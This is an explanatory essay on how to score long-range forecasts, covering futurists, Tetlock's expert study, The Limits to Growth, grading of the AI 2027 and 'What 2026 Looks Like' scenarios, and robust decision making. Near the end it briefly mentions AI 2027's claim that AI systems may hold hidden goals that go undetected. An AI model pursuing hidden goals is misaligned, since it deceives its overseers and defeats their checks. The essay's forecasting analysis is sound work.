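The software engineer Dan Luu rejects both the scoring and the conclusion. He argues that Karnofsky should have counted near misses as misses instead of leaving them out of his percentages. He also found that some predictions marked as right could hardly have been wrong, such as one that the effects of pollution would become more apparent and a string of questions about whether computers would make sport less interesting. Most of the predictions had no date, and Arb gave them the average horizon of the same author's dated ones. Undated predictions are much easier to get right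 because they can come true at any time.

Karnofsky's choice of writers may also have been biased. Lons, commenting on his article, suggests that readers may have come to see these three as the greats of science fiction partly because the futures in their stories turned out to be plausible.

Luu scored futurists' predictions himself in 2022, starting from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and judging each prediction exactly as written. Several futurists were too vague to score. Of the rest, Patrick Dixon got 10 per cent right, Kurzweil 7 per cent and the physicist Michio Kaku 3 per cent. Kurzweil's supporters say he got 86 per cent right, counting 115 of 147 predictions as correct and another 12 as essentially correct because they were only a year or two out. Luu used the list that one of those supporters had cited and found that four of the 59 predictions he could rate were correct.

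Volunteers in two earlier projects rated the predictions Kurzweil made in 1999. They rated about as many of his predictions for 2009 true or weakly true as false or weakly false. For 2019, false predictions outnumbered true ones by almost three to one. Karnofsky calls this record somewhere between mediocre and fine. When Luu averaged the volunteers' ratings for each prediction for 2019, only 3 of 105 came out as plainly true.

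Luu thinks futurists fail because they apply one big idea to subjects they know little about. In 2001, for example, Kurzweil said life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year and would soon rise by more than a full year. Luu finds that the real increase was about 0.2 years a year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. Pessimists did no better. The biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s, and when they didn't, he changed the text to "1970s and 1980s".

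By contrast, Luu gives a score of about 50 per cent to Steve Yegge, a programmer who made nine predictions about his own industry in 2004, and he praises the memos that Microsoft's executives wrote about the internet in the 1990s. He attributes their success to deep knowledge of the subject. He may well be right, but he chose these people from memory because they had done well, and most of Yegge's predictions looked only five to ten years ahead. Luu's work is therefore a strong reason to distrust futurists who grade their own predictions, but much weaker evidence about what makes a good long-range forecaster.

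### Expert probabilities over 25 years

None of these forecasters gave a probability for each prediction, so researchers have had to guess how confident they were. In 1988 and 1997, however, Tetlock asked experts for the probability that nuclear weapons would spread or countries' borders would change within 5, 10 and 25 years. He and his colleagues published the results in 2023, in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. Both kinds of change are rare and usually slow, which made them easier to forecast than, say, the price of oil.

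Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting border changes. Accuracy also fell faster as the forecast period lengthened on subjects where specialists had no advantage to begin with.

A likely reason for the difference is that a country needs years to build a bomb, and specialists know which governments have the reactors, the engineers and the motive. Borders, however, can change because a government suddenly loses control. The Soviet Union looked secure to many people in 1988 but had broken up by the end of 1991.

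Rare events make forecasters look better than they are. Suppose one country in a hundred will acquire nuclear weapons over some period. Someone who knows nothing about the countries but gives each a 1 per cent chance would get a Brier score of 0.0099, close to the perfect score of 0. The comparison with generalists therefore matters more than the experts' own scores. However, that comparison covers only two subjects, and knowing about uranium enrichment may not resemble knowing about a technology that nobody has built.

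### "The Limits to Growth"

*The Limits to Growth* (1972), by Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is probably the best-known set of scenarios built with a computer model. The model, World3, represents population, industry, food, pollution and non-renewable resources such as oil and metal ores.

World3 consists of stocks and flows. A stock is a quantity that builds up or runs down, such as the number of people alive or the number of factories. A flow changes a stock, as births and deaths change a population. At each step in time, the computer calculates

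new stock = old stock + inflow − outflow.

The stocks also affect the flows, which creates feedback. Some of what factories make is machinery for new factories, so industry grows faster the larger it is. Other loops work against growth. As people use up the richest ores, extracting each tonne of metal takes more machinery, which leaves less to invest elsewhere. If industry reinvests 7 per cent of its capital each year and 5 per cent wears out, it grows by 2 per cent. If mining's need for more machinery cuts that investment to 4 per cent, industry shrinks by 1 per cent. Farms then get less fertiliser and fewer tractors, food runs short and the death rate rises.

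Delays make this worse, because pollution can take decades to damage health or crops, and a population with many young people keeps growing after families become smaller. Industry and population can therefore rise well above the level the planet can support before anything slows them down.

The authors ran the model under different assumptions:

- In the standard run, people keep behaving as they did before 1970. Resources become scarce, and industry, food and then population collapse during the twenty-first century.
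- With twice the resources, growth lasts somewhat longer and then pollution causes the collapse.
- With better technology for energy, farming, recycling and pollution control, growth lasts longer still, but it ends before 2100.
- If people also limit births and investment from 1975, the world settles at a comfortable, steady level. If they wait until 2000, it doesn't.

The team gave no probabilities and warned against reading exact dates from the graphs. Mullins found only three forecasts in the book that she could check, and two succeeded.

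Other researchers have compared whole runs with the data. In 2008, Graham Turner, of Australia's national science agency, found that figures for 1970 to 2000 followed the standard run much better than the runs with comprehensive technology or a stabilised world. He reached a similar result with later data in 2014. In 2021, Gaya Herrington used more recent figures and a later version of the model, and found that the data most closely matched the runs with doubled resources and comprehensive technology. In both, growth stops within a decade or two of her data, but a collapse follows in the run with doubled resources and only a moderate decline in the one with comprehensive technology.

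These comparisons are evidence that the world didn't stabilise itself after 1970, and that the model's account of growth was reasonable. They say very little about whether a collapse is coming. Consider a country that uses one tonne of some metal a year and doubles its use every 20 years. Its total use after t years is

(20 / ln 2) × (2^(t/20) − 1).

A country with 200 tonnes of the metal in the ground runs out after about 60 years, and one with 400 tonnes runs out after about 78. For the first 50 years, both countries have exactly the same record of growth as a third country whose supply will never run out, so all three models fit the data perfectly. By Bayes' rule, data that are equally likely under every model don't change the models' relative probabilities.

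There is a little more warning than this in the real world, because mining costs rise before a resource runs out. A researcher testing whether the standard run is right should therefore look at the causes of the turn, such as the share of investment that goes into extracting resources, rather than check again whether population and industry grew as expected.

Arjuna Nebel and colleagues changed World3's parameters in 2023 to match the data more closely. The new version still showed overshoot and collapse, with most of the peaks a few years later and somewhat higher. But the collapse results from causal links that the original authors chose, and the new version keeps those links. Fitting the parameters to decades of growth can't show that the links will operate as the model assumes when growth ends.

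### Muehlhauser's doubts

In *How Feasible Is Long-Range Forecasting?* (2019), written for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser concluded that he could learn little from the record of long-range forecasts because it was too hard to interpret. He also found it difficult to learn from the results of Mullins's study, which he had commissioned.

One of his reasons is that old forecasts are often too vague to judge. The RAND study of 1964 predicted that by 1984 soldiers would have a light, rocket-type personal weapon. The bazooka had existed since 1942, so Mullins's researchers had to assume that the forecasters meant something else. Other forecasts can't be judged because information is missing or because their subject, such as Yugoslavia's economy, no longer exists. More than 40 per cent of the usable forecasts Mullins collected could not be judged, and these may have been less accurate than the rest.

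Muehlhauser also complained that forecasters rarely gave probabilities, that their forecasts usually had no baseline for comparison, and that it was unclear whether they had much incentive to be accurate. *How accurate are your forecasts* (2009), an article by professional futurists, largely confirms the last point. Much of their work belongs to clients and stays private. Clients decide whether to act on a forecast soon after they receive it, so nobody has much reason to check it 20 years later.

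The forecasts people remember are a biased sample. Luu points out that a futurist who makes 500 predictions and gets 4 per cent right still has 20 successes to advertise.

Tetlock's 25-year study addresses three of these doubts for the two subjects it covered, because the experts gave probabilities for clearly defined events and the generalists provided a baseline. Arb's difficulty ratings provide a weaker baseline, because the raters already knew what had happened. Someone who is used to smartphones, for example, will find it hard to judge how strange the idea would have seemed in 1964.

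Other studies are weaker evidence than their headline results suggest. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon*, judged forecasts from the 1990s about military technology in 2020 to be quite accurate overall, though accuracy differed greatly between information technology and other kinds. Muehlhauser lists this study, along with Albright's and Fye's, among those that share many of the limitations he describes.

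No later study has settled whether the old record applies to forecasters who work differently. Karnofsky notes that he and Open Philanthropy's AI forecasters have generally trained in calibration, state probabilities and spend far longer on the arguments than Asimov did. Luu replies that a probability adds nothing if the figures it is based on are guesses. His example is a forecast of transformative AI (AI that would change society drastically), whose probability ranges from 34 to 88 per cent depending on how much cheaper computing becomes after 2025. Luu says the person who made that estimate was not an expert on computer hardware. If Luu is right, training in calibration would help only a little, because the forecast depends mostly on the future price of computing.

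## Scoring AI scenarios against events

Detailed AI scenarios should be easier to score than most forecasts from the 1960s, because they cover only a few years and contain many dates and figures. But careful readers who agree about what has happened can still disagree about whether *AI 2027* predicted it.

### Turning a story into claims

*AI 2027* predicted that in mid-2025 companies would advertise AI agents as personal assistants that could order a burrito, but that the agents would struggle to get widespread usage. It also predicted, in a footnote, that they would score 65 per cent on OSWorld, a test of basic computer tasks. Scorers can look up the OSWorld result, but to judge the usage prediction they need to set a threshold for "widespread", such as a tenth of adults using an agent every week, before the usage figures come out.

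A grader can avoid most arguments by taking five steps:

1. List the claims before checking any outcomes, so that known successes don't influence which sentences count as predictions.
2. Give each claim a date, a source of evidence and a rule for near misses.
3. Mark the essential assumptions, and grade causes separately from outcomes.
4. Write down what a simple alternative, such as a continued trend, would have predicted.
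5. Get two people with no stake in the result to grade separately, and report any claims they couldn't grade.

Even the OSWorld score was hard to compare with the forecast, because a corrected version of the test, OSWorld-Verified, replaced the original after the scenario appeared. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) treated the two versions as interchangeable. On that basis, Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 62 per cent in late September, about a month later and three points lower than forecast. A commenter objected that the best score on the original test was probably nearer 56 per cent, which would be a large miss. The new version had raised one older model's score from 28 to 36 per cent and lowered another's from 38 to 31, so nobody could reliably convert scores between the two versions. The commenter later softened the objection.

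The fourth step shows whether a scenario did better than a ruler. *AI 2027* predicted that agents would score 85 per cent by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing problems in real software. The best score was 74.5. In July 2025, when 13 per cent of the story's timeline had passed, wingspan (2025), in *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule*, checked its progress, and a commenter there listed the scores of successive Claude Sonnet models. They rose from 33.4 per cent in June 2024 to 62.3 per cent in February 2025, or about 3.6 points a month. Continuing that line to the end of August gives 84 per cent. One common measure of skill is

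skill = 1 − (error of the forecast / error of the simple alternative),

which is positive when the forecast does better. Here it is 1 − 10.5/9.5, or about −0.1. The scenario was too fast, but so was the trend, and someone who knew nothing about AI could have made almost the same mistake.

### The record of "What 2026 Looks Like"

Kokotajlo's 2021 story can be checked against more years of events. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) grades the story's claims about its first three years.

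| Verdict | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | All three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 7 | 5 | 7 | 19 |
| Partly right or ambiguous | 1 | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| Wrong | 1 | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Claims graded | 9 | 10 | 16 | 35 |

(The last column is the sum of the others. The post's own totals contain a small mistake.)

Just over half the claims were right, and the share fell from 78 per cent for 2022 to 44 per cent for 2024. The grader scored them on the scale Arb had used for the science-fiction writers, from 0 for wrong to 2 for right, and reports an average of 1.43, compared with 0.82 for Asimov. The yearly figures give an average of 1.34, still much higher than Asimov's. But Asimov was predicting 36 years ahead on average, so the comparison is weak evidence of who was the better forecaster.

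The grader spent about an hour on the assessment, relied mostly on intuition, and drew up the list of claims in 2025, when the outcomes were known. One claim, "In 2022, the hype is building", would have been hard to get wrong. The grader also changed several scores after showing them to Lifland, who works with Kokotajlo, though Lifland didn't check every score. A second grader working from the same text could easily score five or six claims one column higher or lower. That makes the difference between 54 and 45 per cent, for example, meaningless, though it would not turn the story into a failure.

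In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Collier (2026) goes through all of Kokotajlo's 2021 story with him. Kokotajlo's best predictions were about what developers would do next with language models. Before ChatGPT, he expected chatbots, then models that write notes to themselves before answering, then frameworks in which several agents check each other's work, and he got the timing of each roughly right. AI assistants became useful in 2026, as he predicted. He expected American controls on chip exports to China in 2024 and an AI that played Diplomacy about as well as people in 2025. Both came in 2022, although the AI's opponents didn't know they were playing a machine.

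The chip shortage didn't ease in 2024, because new factories were late. AI propaganda had much less visible effect than Kokotajlo feared, and the internet has not split into separate territories. He thinks he may have gone wrong by assuming that technology companies would keep taking sides in politics. He is unsure how much effect propaganda has had, because the people who run networks of fake accounts keep their results private.

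One of the correct predictions looks weaker when its cause is graded separately. Kokotajlo expected capable agents in 2025 because developers would train language models to play games. The agents arrived, but developers had trained them on mathematics, coding and web research instead, so anyone relying on his explanation would have followed the wrong research. He says he should have done more rough arithmetic, because processing video is expensive and few customers would pay for an assistant that plays Minecraft with them.

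Both assessments find that he did better on technology than on society. This matters for *AI 2027* because its early chapters are mostly about technology, but its ending depends on what a few governments and executives decide.

### Measuring pace

A scenario can describe the right events in the right order but at too fast a pace. Forecasters can then measure how much of the scenario's timeline real events cover in a year.

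Suppose a scenario predicts that the length of task AI can complete will rise from 60 to 240 minutes in a year, and it actually reaches 150. Measured in doublings, the increase was 66 per cent of the forecast (log₂(150/60), or 1.32, against 2), but measured in minutes it was 50 per cent (90 against 180).

The right figure depends on the path between the two dates. If the scenario's task length doubles at a steady rate, it reaches 150 minutes after 7.9 months, and the pace is 7.9/12, or 66 per cent. If it rises by 15 minutes every month, it reaches 150 minutes after six months, and the pace is 50 per cent. When a scenario gives only the starting and final values, the grader can choose either figure.

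*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimates that progress in 2025 ran at roughly 65 per cent of the scenario's pace on quantitative measures, though the pace varied a lot between measures. It judges most of the qualitative claims to be on schedule.

| Measure | *AI 2027* | Events |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
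| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead over nearest American rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

Whether the forecast of task length closely matched METR's measurements or clearly missed them depends on which document counts as the forecast. Measured task length rose at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory in the authors' timelines model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the line on a graph they had shared, which contained an error.

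The 65 per cent also depends on how Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged the predictions. Seven of the 15 concern computing power, which mostly grew on schedule, so they averaged within categories first, which gives 58 to 66 per cent. Averaging the 15 predictions directly gives a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84. They have a good reason for preferring categories, which is that they are much less sure what AI will be able to do with a given amount of computing power than how much of it there will be. But they chose, or at least published, this method after the results were in.

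A pace can be turned into a date with

new date = start + (date in the story − start) / pace.

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, depicts an AI that can automate coding by about the beginning of 2027, 1.75 years after publication.

| Pace | Automated coding arrives |
|---|---|
| 58% | April 2028 |
| 66% | November 2027 |
| 75% | August 2027 |
| 84% | May 2027 |

The choice of average alone moves the date by eleven months. The formula also assumes that the pace stays constant, which the authors doubt because they expect spending on training and the hiring of researchers to grow more slowly in future. If the pace stayed at 65 per cent, the story's takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. With that slowdown, their model gives mid-2028 to mid-2030.

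The lowest score went to *uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up AI companies' own software research. It is arguably the most important number in the story, because the later chapters depend on AI accelerating its own development. Second Thoughts (2026), a newsletter, drew attention to the authors' score for uplift, which was only 17 per cent of the forecast pace. Kokotajlo replied that uplift had grown about as fast as he expected, but from a lower starting point. Suppose a story has uplift going from 1.3 to 1.5, and later evidence suggests that it went from 1.1 to 1.3. The increase matches the forecast, but uplift has only reached the story's starting value, so the score shows no progress. Nobody can observe uplift directly, so the starting point is itself a guess. Kokotajlo's reply counters the impression that progress nearly stopped, but a lower starting point still means that AI will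 take longer to reach the point of doing most of the research.

### The August 2026 update

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) raised the estimate to between 70 and 90 per cent, with Kokotajlo settling on about 75. Some of the rise is real. For instance, the leading companies' revenue had moved further ahead of the scenario. But the new figure covers a different set of claims. The update dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which included the large miss on SWE-bench, and the computing predictions for late 2025. It also split uplift into two estimates. Dropping old predictions can be justified when measuring how fast AI is moving now, but showing whether progress sped up between February and August requires calculating both figures from the same list.

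The largest error in the update was about how prominent AI would become in the public's mind, which had not changed at all in the survey the authors used. They wonder whether they chose the wrong measure, since AI seems to them to get more attention than it did a year earlier. They may be right, but it is easy to find a more favourable measure after a prediction has failed.

Lifland and colleagues think the chapter on early 2026, about the automation of coding, held up very well, but the one on mid-2026 did not. In the mid-2026 chapter, China's leadership pools the country's AI projects and makes computing power a priority, which they say has apparently not happened. Some of the chapter's details are still about right. For example, Chinese models in the story are six months behind the best American ones, and the estimated gap is seven months in one version of the update and four in another.

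An average that counts every claim equally understates the importance of this miss, because the race ending depends on a strong Chinese rival, which is OpenBrain's main reason for not pausing. The other large miss makes that ending more plausible. American companies are much more evenly matched than the story supposed, so an executive could refuse to pause for fear of a domestic competitor. The ending could survive, but the story would need different reasons for it.

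### Outside graders

*Checking in on AI-2027* concluded in October 2025 that events were behind the story's schedule "by weeks, not months". Commenters pointed out that a month is a long delay for a prediction made four or five months ahead. If something expected after four months takes five, events are moving at 80 per cent of the predicted pace. At that pace, an event the story places 21 months after publication will take about 26.

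*AI 2027 Tracker* (2026) follows 53 of the story's predictions and publishes the evidence for and against each one, along with what would change its status. In April 2026 it listed 14 as confirmed, 3 as ahead of schedule, 10 as on track, 4 as behind, 13 as just emerging and 9 as not yet testable. If the first three groups count as successes, the success rate is 27 out of 53 (51 per cent) for all the predictions, 27 out of 44 (61 per cent) without the untestable ones, and 27 out of 31 (87 per cent) if the emerging ones are also left out.

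The tracker's author found that predictions about risks tended to come true early and predictions about capabilities late. For example, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws in software, about a year before Agent-2 was expected to do so in the story. But finding flaws is a capability as well as a risk, so the pattern may only show that AI got better at some tasks sooner than at others. The tracker's author has no connection with the AI Futures Project but uses that group's own grading as one of the reference points for the scores, so agreement between the two isn't independent confirmation.

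### Grading the story or its authors

A pace below 100 per cent need not mean that the authors' beliefs were wrong. Commenters on *Checking in on AI-2027* explain why a story made of most likely steps will usually run too fast. Suppose ten steps have to happen one after another, and each has a 50 per cent chance of taking one month, a 30 per cent chance of taking two and a 20 per cent chance of taking six. A story that gives each step its most likely length lasts ten months. The average length of a step is

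0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 6 = 2.3 months,

so the real sequence should take about 23. An author with perfectly accurate beliefs would then expect a pace of about 43 per cent.

An *AI 2027* co-author replied that the team had mixed this method with a check on whether the whole path felt plausible, so the effect is probably smaller than in the example. But the team also said from the start that the story was faster than their median forecasts. *My AI Predictions for 2027* is a sceptic's list of things AI still won't be able to do by the end of that year. In a comment under it, an *AI 2027* co-author agreed with most of the list as a median forecast and wrote that the scenario had been roughly his 80th percentile for speed. He would therefore have expected events to lag behind the story, as they have. The pace figures are useful for adjusting the story's dates, but they are a poor measure of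 how well the team forecasts. To judge that, readers need the probabilities the team stated at the time.

### Forecasts with probabilities and numbers

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* (2026) analyses a survey in which the group AI Digest asked people at the start of 2025 to forecast AI's progress over the year. Respondents expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified to reach 88 per cent by the end of the year, but it reached only 81. They also underestimated the leading AI companies' combined revenue by about half. *AI 2027* also overestimated the score and underestimated revenue, though it came much closer on revenue. Neither set of forecasts was therefore simply too optimistic or too cautious about AI.

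Probabilities can separate these errors more neatly. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) lists two tasks in each of five areas, such as video games and mathematics, that AI might do by the end of the year. It gives the easier task in each area about an 80 per cent chance and the harder one about 20. If these probabilities are well calibrated, AI should manage about four of the five easier tasks and one of the harder ones. If it managed all ten, the squared error would be 0.04 for each easier task and 0.64 for each harder one. The Brier score would then be 0.34, worse than the 0.25 from saying 50 per cent every time. That result would show that AI had progressed faster than forecast, without any argument over what a sentence in a story meant. Ten forecasts about one year are still too few to judge calibration well, particularly because one surprisingly good model could do several of the tasks at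 once.

The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, has one of the longer records. It has graded 69 of its own forecasts, each made about a year ahead between 2018 and 2025. It counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, a success rate of 48 per cent, or 57 per cent with half credit for partial hits. "What 2026 Looks Like" did slightly better at up to three years ahead, but neither set of forecasts had a fixed level of difficulty, so the two rates don't show which is the better forecaster. Still, the report's record suggests that people who follow AI closely get about half of their year-ahead predictions wrong or only partly right.

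### The British scenarios of 2023

A fair way to score the Government Office for Science's 2023 scenarios is to check whether events are staying within the range covered by their five uncertainties, and whether the assumptions fixed in every scenario still hold. A hit rate would be meaningless because the scenarios are set in 2030 and were given no probabilities.

The bottom of the range for capability was too low. It described AI that only responds to requests, but by 2025 companies were already selling agents that made substantial changes to code by themselves. The office raised the bottom of the range in 2026, and has also done so for use. "Slow Burn", which now has the lowest score for use, describes firms using AI widely, so the office no longer considers it plausible that most firms will ignore AI.

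Access to AI could still turn out to be wide or restricted. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), which grades Aschenbrenner's 2024 forecasts, estimates that the leading Chinese models DeepSeek V4 and Qwen 3.7 Max are about three to six months behind the best proprietary models and cost a fraction as much. It concludes that he was wrong to predict that secret methods would give American companies a lasting lead. These findings favour the 2023 scenarios with wide access, but a lag of a few months could matter a great deal if progress speeds up.

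The new edition still has scenarios at both ends of the safety scale, so the office evidently thinks the evidence rules out neither. It now allows for more cooperation than before. None of the five 2023 scenarios scored above 3 out of 5 for cooperation, while "Augmented Growth" now scores 5. The earlier set may therefore have left out a future worth planning for, though nothing yet shows that it will happen.

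The two fixed assumptions were really forecasts, and events have matched them well. The most advanced models have kept improving, and a few companies are still at the frontier.

### What a good score can hide

Authors can grade their own predictions strictly and still mislead readers. Lifland and Kokotajlo judged uplift against their original estimate, which made their result worse, and admitted that some of their successful claims were already true when they published them. They were less strict about their claim on personal assistants, which they marked correct partly because an advertisement showed an agent booking a trip instead of ordering food. That verdict is reasonable, but a hostile grader might have insisted on an example of ordering food. They published each prediction with its evidence, which at least lets other people dispute individual verdicts.

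Selection is a bigger problem for the 2021 story. Suppose 50 people write scenarios, and each has a 2 per cent chance of looking this good by luck. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 per cent, and people will remember that one. *2025 in AI predictions* gives an idea of how many forecasts there are to choose from. One of the failures it lists is a prediction that AI would score 75 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of expert knowledge, by the end of the year. The best score it found was about 37 per cent.

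*AI 2027* is less affected by this selection bias. Kokotajlo was already known for "What 2026 Looks Like" when he wrote it, so it drew attention before anyone could check its predictions. Its record since April 2025 is therefore a better test of his method than the earlier story's record, though the earlier record is more impressive.

That test has mostly covered the easy part. One reader of Second Thoughts complained that *AI 2027* is really two stories, an ordinary one up to early 2027 and then an enormous jump, and that success in the first doesn't imply the second. A sceptic commenting on *Checking in on AI-2027* expected much the same technical progress as the authors until the start of 2027 and disagreed only about what comes next. Bayes' rule shows how little the early chapters can then contribute. Suppose someone gives the explosive view a 20 per cent chance, and thinks the events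 of 2025 and early 2026 had a 70 per cent chance if it is right and a 60 per cent chance if it is wrong. Seeing them happen raises the 20 per cent only to

(0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.6) ≈ 0.23.

Lifland objects that some evidence will distinguish the two views before AI becomes very powerful, and he is probably right. Uplift is the best candidate, since the explosive view requires it to grow quickly and a sceptic can expect it to level off. Lifland and Kokotajlo say they will track it, but admit that even by the end of 2026 it will be hard to tell with confidence whether takeoff will begin in 2027. The story's claims about AI systems' hidden goals are even harder to test, because, as a commenter on the grading observed, nobody can check whether a model was aligned until something goes wrong.

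Finally, a published forecast can change what people do, which is known as *reflexivity*. Suppose a disaster has a 30 per cent chance if governments do nothing and a 10 per cent chance if they act, and suppose that publishing a probability of p makes them act with probability 2p. The chance of disaster after publication is then

0.3 − 0.2 × 2p.

In this example, publishing a forecast of 30 per cent lowers the true probability to 18 per cent. The only forecast that remains correct once everyone has read it is about 21 per cent. Real forecasters can't do this calculation because they have no formula for how governments will respond. But the example shows why a warning that works will look exaggerated afterwards. A forecast can also help bring about what it describes, for example if officials read about a race with China and decide to compete.

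Reflexivity affects some claims much more than others. *AI 2027* is unlikely to have changed a model's score on a coding test within five months. It could more easily affect politics, which its authors are trying to influence. According to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee in September 2026, two months after the group published its plan for slowing AI down.

Since August 2026, the group's forecasts have assumed that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, which avoids having to guess what governments will do. But if a government slows AI down, a missed date will no longer count against the forecast, and nobody will be able to score it. The group could fix this by also publishing the probability of a slowdown and its forecasts for a world in which one happens.

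## Testing plans against scenarios

A scenario can improve a decision without coming true. A hospital that rehearses for a flood may discover that nobody can reach the night staff by phone, which would matter just as much in a fire. Scenario planners often make claims like this, and a few researchers have tested them by comparing people's judgements before and after they used scenarios.

### Experiments on judgement

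People asked for a range with a 90 per cent chance of containing, say, the price of oil in ten years usually give one that is too narrow. Schoemaker (1993), in *Multiple scenario development*, found that working with scenarios widened the ranges business students gave for uncertain quantities. He explained this as one bias correcting another. People overestimate how likely a detailed story is, as the forecasters in Istanbul did, so a vivid story about an unusual future makes them less sure of their first guess. But scenarios extreme enough to seem implausible to the students could narrow the ranges instead.

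A wider range isn't always better. One standard score for a 90 per cent range adds its width to 20 times the distance by which the true value falls outside it, and lower scores are better. Suppose a student's range for the oil price is $80 to $100 before reading scenarios and $60 to $120 afterwards. If the price is $110, the first range scores 20 + 20 × 10 = 220 and the second scores 60. If the price is $90, the first scores 20 and the second 60. Widening helps people who were overconfident, as most are, but Schoemaker's result is about the width of the ranges, not their accuracy.

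In *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, Meissner and Wulf (2013) studied framing, the tendency to judge the same option differently depending on whether its description emphasises gains or losses. For example, a manager may approve a project described as having an 80 per cent chance of success but reject the same project when it is described as having a 20 per cent chance of failure. Management students who used scenario planning on a business case were less affected by framing than students who used conventional strategy tools, and they also made higher-quality decisions. However, the case was an exercise, so no real results could confirm that the decisions were better.

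In *Effect of scenario planning on field experts' judgment of long-range investment decisions*, Phadnis and colleagues (2015) asked transport experts in planning workshops to judge possible infrastructure investments before and after using scenarios. Experts who had worked through a scenario thought better of an investment if it was useful there and worse of it if it wasn't, which suggests that an expert who sees only one scenario will tend to plan for that one. Using several scenarios made them favour more flexible investments. Scenarios did not make the experts less confident in general. The study doesn't show whether scenarios improved their judgment, because nobody knows yet which investments will pay off.

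### Thousands of futures

A single scenario can bias a planner towards it, and an obvious remedy is to use a great many. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), researchers at RAND, did this in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, using a method now known as *robust decision making*. Analysts start with a plan rather than a forecast, and look for futures in which the plan fails.

1. Build a computer model that links the plan and the uncertain factors to the results people care about.
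2. Run the plan through thousands of futures, each with different values for the uncertain factors.
3. Find what the futures in which it does badly have in common.
4. Revise the plan to deal with those futures, and run it again.

Suppose the official deciding whether to pay for retraining call-centre staff runs her plan through 2,000 futures, and it fails in 300. She searches for what the failures have in common and finds that 240 of them are among the 320 futures in which AI learns to do the jobs the staff are retraining for within three years and unemployment is above 8 per cent. These two conditions describe well what would go wrong, because they cover 80 per cent of the failures and the plan fails in 75 per cent of the futures that meet them. She could pay for the courses in stages and stop if AI starts to do the jobs they lead to. The 300 failures don't mean that the plan has a 15 per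 cent chance of failing, because she chose the futures to cover the possibilities, not in proportion to how likely they are.

Lempert, Popper and Bankes used the example of keeping the world economy growing for a century without ruining the environment. They used a simple model called Wonderland, which divides the world into a rich North and a poor South, and varied assumptions such as economic growth and how quickly each region could reduce pollution per unit of output. They first tried policies that stayed the same whatever happened. Carrying on as before failed in futures where the economy grew faster than technology improved. A crash programme to cut pollution did well in those futures, but wasted money in futures where pollution would have fallen anyway.

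They then tried a policy that set an environmental target and adjusted efforts to meet it. This failed in futures where meeting the target was very expensive, so they added a safety valve that relaxed the target if costs rose too far. The revised policy did reasonably well across a much wider range of futures, and for people who weighed growth and the environment differently. They presented this as a demonstration of the method, since the Wonderland model is far too simple to base a century of policy on.

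The method's main weakness is that all the futures come from one model. If the model leaves out a cause of failure, running it a million times won't reveal that cause. This is a bigger problem for AI than for water supply or flood defence, because no model of how governments would behave during an intelligence explosion has a track record.

### Regret, with and without probabilities

Robust decision making often compares plans by their *regret*, the amount by which a plan falls short of the best available plan in a given future:

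regret of plan p in future s = best score of any plan in s − score of p in s.

Suppose a government has three plans for AI. The table gives each plan's score in three futures, with its regret in brackets.

| | Slow progress | Continued progress | Fast progress | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 10 (0) | 6 (1) | 0 (8) | 8 |
| Plan B | 6 (4) | 7 (0) | 5 (3) | 4 |
| Plan C | 3 (7) | 5 (2) | 8 (0) | 7 |

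Plan B has the smallest maximum regret, so it is the most robust by this rule, which doesn't require estimating how likely each future is. It is also the only plan that scores at least 5 in every future.

Now suppose the probabilities of slow, continued and fast progress are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Plan A's expected score is

0.7 × 10 + 0.2 × 6 + 0.1 × 0 = 8.2,

against 6.1 for B and 3.9 for C. A government that chose B because it was robust would give up about a quarter of the expected score to protect itself against a future with a one in ten chance. That may be sensible if a score of 0 means catastrophe, but it is a choice about how much safety is worth, and avoiding probabilities hides it.

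The regret rule gives fast progress the same influence whether its probability is 10 per cent or one in a million. If the government left that future out of the table, A would have the smallest maximum regret. So a planner who assigns no probabilities still has to decide which futures are likely enough to include. The result also depends on which plans are on the list. If someone proposes a Plan D that scores 0, 0 and 14, the largest regrets of A, B and C become 14, 9 and 7, and C becomes the most robust, even though the original plans' scores have not changed.

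A government can often choose a plan without knowing the exact probabilities. If the chance of continued progress stays at 20 per cent, A has a higher expected score than B whenever the chance of fast progress is below one third. Officials who disagree about whether that chance is 5 or 25 per cent can still agree on A, while those who put it at 40 per cent should prefer B. Robust decision making seems most useful when applied this way. Its search for failures shows which uncertainties matter, and planners then only have to judge whether a probability is above or below a threshold.

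### Scenario scrutiny

Writing down what people would do can help show whether a treaty has a loophole that somebody would exploit, which thousands of model runs can't. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* proposes testing a plan by trying to write one plausible story in which the plan makes the world better. The writer keeps asking what happens next, and whether anyone in the story is passing up an action that would serve their interests. The purpose is to strengthen a particular plan, whereas scenario planning explores what could happen.

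| Proposal | What its author would have to describe | Weakness this could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Develop AGI democratically, with many nations | Who decides what, and how | The phrase may just be a label for good intentions |
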